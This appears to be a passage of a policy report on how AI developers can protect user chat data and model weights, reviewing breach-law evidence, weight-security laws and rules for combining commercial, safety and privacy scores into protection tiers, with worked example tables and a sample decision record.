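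An earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. The longer period gives more reason to trust the later result, but the change suggests that the effect is small and hard to measure. Many victims never report identity theft, and a law that makes people more aware of it could increase reports even as thefts fall, which would make the laws appear less effective than they are.

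The study also can't show how much of the benefit came from better security. A customer who hears about a breach can cancel a card or freeze their credit, which prevents fraud even if the company's security doesn't improve. Users of AI services have no similar way to limit the harm from a leaked conversation, so notice laws probably help them less.

Murciano-Goroff (2019) looked more directly at what companies did by examining the web-server software of more than 200,000 American organisations between 2000 and 2018, treating older versions as a sign of neglected security. The notice laws led companies to run newer software, but the improvement was small. Web servers are only one part of a company's defences, although attackers can easily find out-of-date software on them.

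### What did the GDPR change?

The GDPR's effect on breaches is harder to measure because the regulation also changed how many breaches companies report. The law firm DLA Piper counted more than 160,000 notifications in the GDPR's first 20 months. Most of those breaches would probably have stayed private under the old rules, so a rise in the count doesn't mean that security got worse. The GDPR also took effect across the EU on one day, so researchers can't compare countries that adopted it earlier with those that adopted it later.

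Demirer and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by measuring stored data instead of breaches. They used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare its European customers with similar American ones before and after the GDPR. Two years after the rules took effect, European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing with it than they otherwise would have.

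This may be the most encouraging result for user data, but the harm from breaches didn't necessarily fall by 26%. Companies probably deleted their least useful data first, which could have been old server records rather than anything sensitive. The study also treats the reduction partly as a cost, because data is an input to production. It estimates that the GDPR made data about 20% more expensive for European companies.

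An AI developer may respond differently because old conversations are valuable to it for training and misuse monitoring. Many ordinary businesses kept data only because storage was cheap, so the companies in the study had more data that they could delete without losing much of value.

There is less evidence on fines. Ford and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a listed company's shares fell by about 1% on average in the days after a GDPR fine was announced, and that the lost market value usually far exceeded the fine. If that is right, companies stand to lose more from enforcement than the fines alone suggest. But the sample was small, a few days of share prices can reflect other news, and investors' reactions don't show whether the company then improved its defences.

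### Paperwork or protection?

A common objection is that privacy law makes companies spend money on paperwork rather than on protecting data. Lawyers can produce a policy or an impact assessment in weeks, and a regulator can check that it exists. Rebuilding the access controls on a chat database takes much longer and is harder for an outsider to inspect. A company that wants to look compliant at the lowest cost will therefore start with documents, and some companies will do nothing more.

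A 2019 British government survey fits this account. Thirty per cent of businesses said they had changed their cyber security because of the GDPR. Of these, 60% had written new policies, but only 15% had given staff extra training and 11% had changed firewalls or system settings. The survey covered businesses of all sizes, many of which hold little personal data, so a large chat service may have done more.

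Studies of American hospitals test the objection better because they compare security measures with later breaches. Miller and Tucker (2011) found no drop in publicised data losses at hospitals that used encryption software. Losses from internal fraud and missing equipment increased. One explanation is that encryption doesn't stop employees who are allowed to read the records, and that staff become careless when they believe the data is safe. Many state notice laws exempt encrypted data, so a hospital could have bought the software partly to avoid announcing breaches.

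Angst and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. Security products did less to prevent breaches at hospitals that appeared to adopt technology mainly for show than at those that built it into their daily work. The researchers inferred which group a hospital belonged to from traits such as its size, age and history with technology, so they may have misclassified many hospitals.

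Kwon and Johnson (2014) studied when healthcare organisations invested in security and how long they then went without a failure. Investing before a breach worked better than investing after one, but the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. Legal pressure may push the least interested organisations to invest, and these organisations probably make the worst use of what they buy.

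Capita's breach shows how staff can fall short of a written rule. The company's systems raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes of the intrusion. Its target was to respond within an hour, but it took 58 hours, during which the attacker could move through the network.

The objection is strongest against duties to write things down, and weaker against duties that change what a thief can take. The drops in stored data and identity theft were practical changes, though some of the drop in identity theft may have come from customers protecting themselves. Documentation can also help, since a team that has to list every copy of its chat logs may find one it had forgotten. Regulators could get more protection from the same law by asking for test results, such as how quickly a company noticed a simulated theft from its memory store.

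None of these studies covers an AI developer or measures the harm people fear most from leaked chats. Together, they are evidence that legal pressure improves protection somewhat, but not that a company with good compliance documents has a secure database.

### Laws about securing model weights

Until recently, no general law required developers to protect weights because of what a thief could do with them, but three laws now address this.

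| Law | Who is bound | What they must do | Maximum penalty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Secure the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers since August 2026; no known fine |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most computing-intensive models, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; no known penalty |
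| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that leading models exceed. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for these models without defining it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Companies can choose to sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it.

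Signatories state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups, and take measures to match. They protect a model's weights until they delete or publish them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because stealing it would add little danger. This exemption closely follows the safety ranking. The GDPR has no equivalent, so a chat database needs protection even if a more sensitive one has already leaked.

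The code also requires developers to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, while the GDPR allows 72 hours for reporting a breach of personal data. The GDPR can also require companies to warn the people a breach puts at risk, but neither the code nor the Act requires a developer to warn the public that someone has stolen a dangerous model.

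California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer has to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification, and the state can penalise it for not following that description. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply with weak protections as long as they match its description. A developer must report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The heading of the attorney general's November complaint cites the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes instead of SB 53, which suggests that older, general laws may be more useful against a developer with billions in revenue.

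New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to follow California's text closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The bill the legislature first passed would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### Does privacy still have the stronger sanction?

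In Europe, the maximum fines for failing to protect model weights and user data are now similar. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million over its weights, and up to €400 million or €800 million over user data, depending on which GDPR duties it violated. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the market, which might cost the developer more than any fine.

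Privacy law nevertheless puts more pressure on developers at present than the AI Act does. Regulators have enforced it for eight years and have fined companies in other industries for security failures. It gives victims a right to compensation, which the AI Act doesn't, and its notification rules make it harder for developers to stay silent about breaches. It also covers small intermediaries such as the makers of Chat & Ask AI, whose own models, if any, would fall far below the AI Act's threshold.

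The difference is much larger in the United States. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, compared with at least $107 million in statutory damages for a breach of covered data about a million Californians. A developer that ranked its assets only by legal exposure would therefore put user data above weights in both the United States and Europe.

That lead could disappear quickly. The Commission has been able to fine general-purpose AI providers for only four months. Even a fine of 1% of turnover for badly protected weights would cost the same developer €200 million, far more than any AI developer is known to have paid over the security of its users' conversations.

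## How can the three rankings be combined in one classification scheme?

An engineer who sets up a new database has to know which controls to apply, and three rankings that disagree don't settle that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company may protect its assets at different levels, but the company still needs a rule for turning commercial, safety and privacy scores into protection tiers. Four rules are worth comparing:

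- A weighted sum gives each score a share of the total, so a high score on one scale can make up for a low score on another.
- The highest-score rule places an asset in the tier that matches whichever of its three scores is highest.
- A legal minimum gives every asset the protection the law requires, then spends whatever remains in order of safety scores.
- Separate labels keep the three scores apart, and each label triggers its own controls.

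### How US agencies use the highest score

The best-known version of the highest-score rule is in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must follow the standard for everything except classified information and national security systems, and private operators of critical infrastructure may choose to use it.

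An agency rates each type of information as low, moderate or high for three kinds of failure. A loss of confidentiality means someone sees the information without permission. A loss of integrity means someone wrongly alters or destroys it, and a loss of availability means people who need it can't get it. A computer system that holds several types of information takes the highest rating among them for each kind of failure, which NIST calls the high water mark.

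One of the standard's examples is a power plant's control system, which holds sensor readings and routine administrative records. Disclosing the readings would do no harm, but false or missing readings could be disastrous, so managers rate them high for integrity and availability. They rate the administrative records low on all three. The system as a whole is therefore low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because an intruder could learn how the system works.

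NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006) reduces the system's three ratings to one, again by taking the highest. The power plant's system is then rated high-impact, and the agency has to start from the full list of high-impact controls. NIST justifies this by arguing that a failure of one kind usually leads to the others. That is plausible for a single database, since an intruder who can alter records can often read them too. But a thief who reads a million memory stores is no closer to building a weapon, so it's a poor argument for merging privacy with safety.

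The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets the rules for the systems FIPS 199 leaves out, rejected the final step. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) keeps the three ratings separate. CNSS argues that this lets agencies match controls to systems more precisely and make fewer adjustments afterwards.

Private organisations use the highest score as well. Under Harvard University's *Classify Risk*, a system that stores only public data still belongs in Level 4 of 5 if the university can't function without it. Trade secrets and health data covered by the GDPR are both in Level 4, so an administrator can't tell from the level alone whether a leak would hurt a patient or the university.

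FIPS 199 has the same weakness, because it rates harm to individuals and harm to the agency on one scale. Its examples of high impact on individuals involve death or life-threatening injury. A leaked diagnosis that cost someone a job would probably be rated moderate, as would a significant financial loss to the agency.

### Australia scores harm to people separately

The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Industry Data Classification Framework* (2026) is a voluntary scheme for businesses. On its worksheet, a business rates harm to individuals and harm to the organisation separately, each from very low to very high. In one example, attackers steal the names, addresses and bank details of 2,000 customers. The company rates the harm to its customers as moderate and the harm to itself as very high.

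A loss can also rate low for the company but high for the people whose data it holds. The Australian Department of Home Affairs compares a small firm that loses its only 100 customer records with a corporation that loses 100 out of a million. The loss might halt the small firm's main services but would barely affect the corporation. The 100 customers could suffer just as much in either case, so a company that rated only its own losses would miss the harm to them.

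The organisation then chooses one of six security levels, from DSL-0 to DSL-5+, according to the possible harm and how much risk it will accept. This single level combines the two ratings, and the framework leaves the organisation to decide how to merge them. To combine different kinds of harm to the organisation, the framework suggests taking the highest rating as a cautious option. It also mentions a composite score, which it attributes to FIPS 199, although FIPS 199 takes the highest value.

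An organisation can add markers, such as "Personal Privacy" or "Intellectual Property", to show why data is sensitive. These markers resemble separate labels, but they are optional, and a company that receives the data can ignore them unless it has agreed to follow them.

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) comes closer to using labels that trigger controls. It has three lists of security controls, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and a separate privacy list that applies at every impact level, so a low security rating doesn't remove the privacy controls. However, neither the law nor the main federal policy on information management requires agencies to use the privacy list.

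An AI developer would have to add a safety score to the Australian worksheet, because the worksheet's question about individuals concerns people whose own information might leak. It doesn't cover a stranger someone attacks using stolen model weights.

### Six items scored from 1 to 5

The scores below are the author's illustration. A score of 5 means the greatest harm, unlike in the earlier table of five assets, where 1 marked the asset most in need of protection.

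| Item | Commercial | Safety | Privacy | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat log | 2 | 1 | 4 | Rivals gain little, but some chats in any large store concern illness, debt or family |
| Memory store | 2 | 2 | 5 | It summarises a person's life, and an attacker who alters it could mislead the assistant |
| Business upload | 4 | 1 | 3 | It may contain a customer's prices and plans, along with some staff details |
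| Logs flagged for biological misuse | 1 | 4 | 4 | Some replies may be dangerous, and some users are wrongly under suspicion |
| De-identified training set made from chats | 4 | 2 | 3 | It helps to improve models, and the text may still identify people |
| Current model weights | 5 | 5 | 2 | A thief could run the model, which may have memorised some personal data |

The next table applies the four rules. The sum weights the scores equally and rounds their average to the nearest tier. For the legal minimum, the author set the required tier one below the privacy score, since Article 32 requires only proportionate protection. An item is then raised if its safety score is higher than its legal minimum.

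| Item | Weighted sum | Highest score | Legal minimum, then safety | Separate labels (commercial, safety, privacy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat log | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2, 1, 4 |
| Memory store | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2, 2, 5 |
| Business upload | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4, 1, 3 |
| Logs flagged for biological misuse | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1, 4, 4 |
| De-identified training set | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Current model weights | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5, 5, 2 |

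Under every rule, model weights need at least as much protection as any other asset, but the rankings differ for almost everything below them. The ordinary chat log, the business upload and the training set all move between tiers 2 and 4 depending on the rule.

### What a weighted sum hides

The sum puts the memory store in tier 3, level with the training set, although a leaked memory store could do its subject more harm than any other item on the list. A developer that cared more about revenue might give commercial value 60% of the total and the other two scores 20% each. The training set would then score 3.4, the business upload 3.2 and the memory store only 2.6. Article 32 doesn't let a developer weaken security on the grounds that the data is worth little to competitors, even if the developer applies a consistent formula.

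The sum also gives the model weights too little protection. They drop to tier 4 because they reveal little about individuals, but that doesn't affect what a thief could do with them.

Changing the shares can't solve both problems. Let p be the share given to privacy. The memory store scores 2 on both of the other scales, so its total is

2(1 − p) + 5p = 2 + 3p

The model weights score 5 on both of the other scales, so their total is

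5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p

A total has to reach 4.5 to round up to tier 5. The memory store reaches 4.5 only if privacy counts for at least five-sixths of the total, and the model weights reach it only if privacy counts for at most one-sixth, so no formula of this kind can put both in the top tier.

Adding the scores is doubtful in any case, because the scores only rank harms. A step from 4 to 5 on the safety scale might mean a thousand times as many deaths, while a step from 1 to 2 adds almost no harm. The worked budget avoided this problem by adding expected losses in dollars, but it required estimates that nobody can make reliably.

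Adding the scores does limit the effect of a single bad one. If someone overrates an item by one point on one scale, the average of the three moves by a third of a point. Under the highest-score rule, the same mistake can move the item up a whole tier.

### When a memory store shares a tier with model weights

The highest-score rule protects users better than the sum because a low score can never cancel a high one. But each tier comes with a fixed set of controls. If tier 5 uses the SL5 draft's isolated network, the assistant can't fetch a user's memories when she opens the app. The Australian framework leads to a similar problem one level lower. It expects DSL-4 systems to be separate, in most cases, from an organisation's everyday systems, and to make it very difficult for users to take data out, whereas a memory store has to supply data all day.

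The developer could switch off the memory feature, which might be right for some products. Otherwise it would be tempted to loosen the tier 5 requirements until the service worked, which would weaken the protection of the model weights, or to lower the memory store's score to 4 without believing that score was correct.

Encryption can reduce the protection that some copies of user data need. The Australian Department of Home Affairs lets an organisation classify a strongly encrypted file at a lower level than the data inside it, as long as the key stays at the data's own level. In its example, a USB stick carrying encrypted DSL-4 data needs only DSL-1 protection. A developer could treat backups of its memory stores the same way. The live store would still need the full protection of its tier, because the service has to decrypt a memory to use it.

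The rule also gives little help with priorities, because all six items land in the top two tiers and mixing data pushes them higher. For example, if a developer keeps chats and memories in one database, the chats rise to tier 5 as well.

A small company might still do well with this rule. The maker of an app that passes messages to other developers' models has no weights to isolate, so it can design its top tier around chat data from the start.

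### A legal minimum, with safety deciding the rest

This rule gives the most sensible single tiers for four of the six items. The memory store gets tier 4, which is strong enough to protect its contents but still lets the service run. The model weights start at tier 1 because privacy law requires little protection for them, but safety concerns raise them to tier 5. The flagged logs rise from tier 3 to tier 4.

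The outcome depends on how much work the developer can do. Suppose raising an item by one tier always takes the same amount of work. Safety then requires five steps, four for the model weights and one for the flagged logs. If the developer could take only three, the model weights would stop at tier 4 and the flagged logs would stay at tier 3.

A minimum for users can also leave the public less safe. In the worked budget, with harm to outsiders included, reserving $10 million for the chat logs would leave $14.3 million for the model weights. Compared with the best split without a minimum, the expected loss from the logs would fall from $29 million to about $17 million, but the loss from the weights would rise from $93 million to about $123 million. The total expected loss would be $17 million higher. A developer that finds this unacceptable should increase the budget rather than lower the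 minimum.

The rule works poorly for the two items in tier 2. A manufacturer that uploaded its price list would expect stronger protection, but the rule ignores the commercial score. The developer can fix this by counting its contracts as part of the legal minimum, since a promise of strong security to a business customer is also binding.

The training set is harder to classify. Harvard University assigns Level 2 to de-identified research data that its own staff collected. Under the Australian default, new data that a recipient makes from classified data keeps the level of its source unless the original owner agrees to lower it. A developer that followed the Australian approach would start the training set at tier 3, the same tier as the chats it came from. That seems the better default for conversations, since removing identifying details can fail, as it may have with OpenAI's 53 leaked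 images. A team that wants a lower tier should first test how many people it can identify from a sample.

### What separate labels cost

With separate labels, the memory store's 5 for privacy triggers only privacy controls. The developer might encrypt each user's memories with a different key, stop staff from searching them and delete entries that the assistant no longer needs. The store can stay online with these controls in place. The model weights get an isolated network and limits on outbound traffic because of their safety label, while the business upload gets storage separate from other customers' files because of its commercial label. The flagged logs need two sets of strict controls: few people should be able to read them, since a reply could be dangerous, and the developer should delete the harmless ones quickly.

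A mistake in one score also does less damage, because it changes only the controls attached to that label.

Using three labels makes the scheme more complex. A scheme with five tiers needs five lists of controls, whereas three labels with five levels each need 15. Somebody has to write those lists, keep them consistent and teach engineers to apply them, and an engineer who must read three labels has more chances to get one wrong. Using three levels per label would cut the number of lists to nine. NIST needs only four lists because it uses a single list for privacy, but an AI developer that copied this would give a billing address the same privacy controls as a diagnosis.

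A developer with its own leading model would probably do best with separate labels, each with three levels. It can keep the other lists short by putting common measures, such as physical sign-in keys and prompt software updates, in a basic list for every system. It should treat the legal minimum as fixed and use safety scores to decide which remaining work to do first when engineers are scarce. No study appears to have compared how many breaches organisations suffer under different combination rules, so this judgement rests on the worked example and on how the controls operate.

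### Who should decide when labels conflict?

Some controls conflict. The safety lead may want every chat flagged for biological misuse kept for two years, to recognise someone who returns under another account. Under the privacy label, those chats should be deleted early, and the security chief may not want to guard another archive of dangerous text.

The data protection officer might seem the natural judge. The GDPR requires a company to appoint one if its core activities include large-scale processing of sensitive data or large-scale, systematic monitoring of people, so a company running a big consumer chat service would almost certainly need one. Under Article 38, the company must involve the officer early in all questions about personal data and provide the necessary resources. It can't tell the officer what conclusions to reach, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. The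 officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

But the law requires the officer to advise and check, and an officer who also made the decisions would be less independent. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a German case, C-453/21, that a conflict of interest can arise when an officer's other duties involve determining the purposes and methods of processing. In 2020 the Belgian regulator had fined a company €50,000 because its officer also ran compliance, risk management and audit. An officer who decided how long to keep flagged chats would later have to check that decision.

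The CNSS rules for US national security systems divide the work in a useful way. The senior privacy official or a delegate must approve the finding that a system does or doesn't handle personal information. The system's owner must also consult that official, but doesn't need their approval, before using a security control that could itself intrude on privacy, such as video surveillance. NIST also makes the security and privacy teams jointly responsible for a system's security rating when it processes personal data.

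An AI developer could adapt this by having the safety lead set the safety score, the head of product set the commercial score, and a privacy manager set the privacy score. The data protection officer, a different person from the privacy manager, would check the privacy score. The security chief would choose controls that satisfy all three labels and show that they work.

If the people responsible for the three rankings can't agree, one named executive should decide, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the product. That executive shouldn't be able to set protection below the legal minimum, however strong the commercial or safety case. Above that minimum, the safety lead's view should normally prevail where a mistake could kill many people, and the privacy manager's where it would mainly harm the people in the records. Until the executive decides, the stricter access rules should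 apply, and nobody should delete the disputed data unless a legal deadline requires it. The data protection officer should be able to take an objection to the board.

### What should the record contain?

Article 30 of the GDPR requires companies to keep a written record of how they process personal data and show it to the regulator on request. A controller's record covers the purposes of the processing, the kinds of data and recipients, and, where possible, deletion periods and a general description of the security measures. It doesn't have to explain why the company chose one measure over another, so a classification decision needs a separate record. The example below is invented, and its retention periods match the access table proposed earlier for a consumer chat service.

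| Entry | Logs flagged for biological misuse |
|---|---|
| Data and location | Flagged chats and replies, in a separate encrypted store |
| Scores | Commercial 1, safety 4, privacy 4, with a sentence of reasons for each |
| Disagreement | The safety lead wanted to keep everything for two years; the privacy manager wanted to delete everything after 30 days |
| Decision | 30 days for chats that reviewers clear; up to two years for confirmed serious violations |
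| Data protection officer's advice | Supported the split, but asked for one year as the upper limit |
| Reason for departing from the advice | Two confirmed offenders had returned after more than a year |
| Decision-maker and date | Chief operating officer, 3 November 2026 |
| Evidence that the controls work | Results of a deletion test, a sample of the access log and a simulated theft |
| Next review | May 2027, or earlier after a breach or a major change to the classifier |

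The entry about departing from the officer's advice follows a recommendation from the EU's regulators that companies write down their reasons for doing so. The entry also makes the decision easier to challenge. For example, if no offender had ever returned after a year, the case for the second year would be weak.

A regulator investigating a breach would look for the scores and the reasons behind them. An auditor would check whether the company did what it had written down, for instance by looking for cleared chats still stored on day 31. Both need the version of the record that applied at the time, so the company should date each change and keep the old entries. A record written after a breach would be much less convincing.

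Like the access log, the record shouldn't quote any chats. It still needs protection, because a thief could learn from it where the dangerous conversations are and which defences the company decided not to build.
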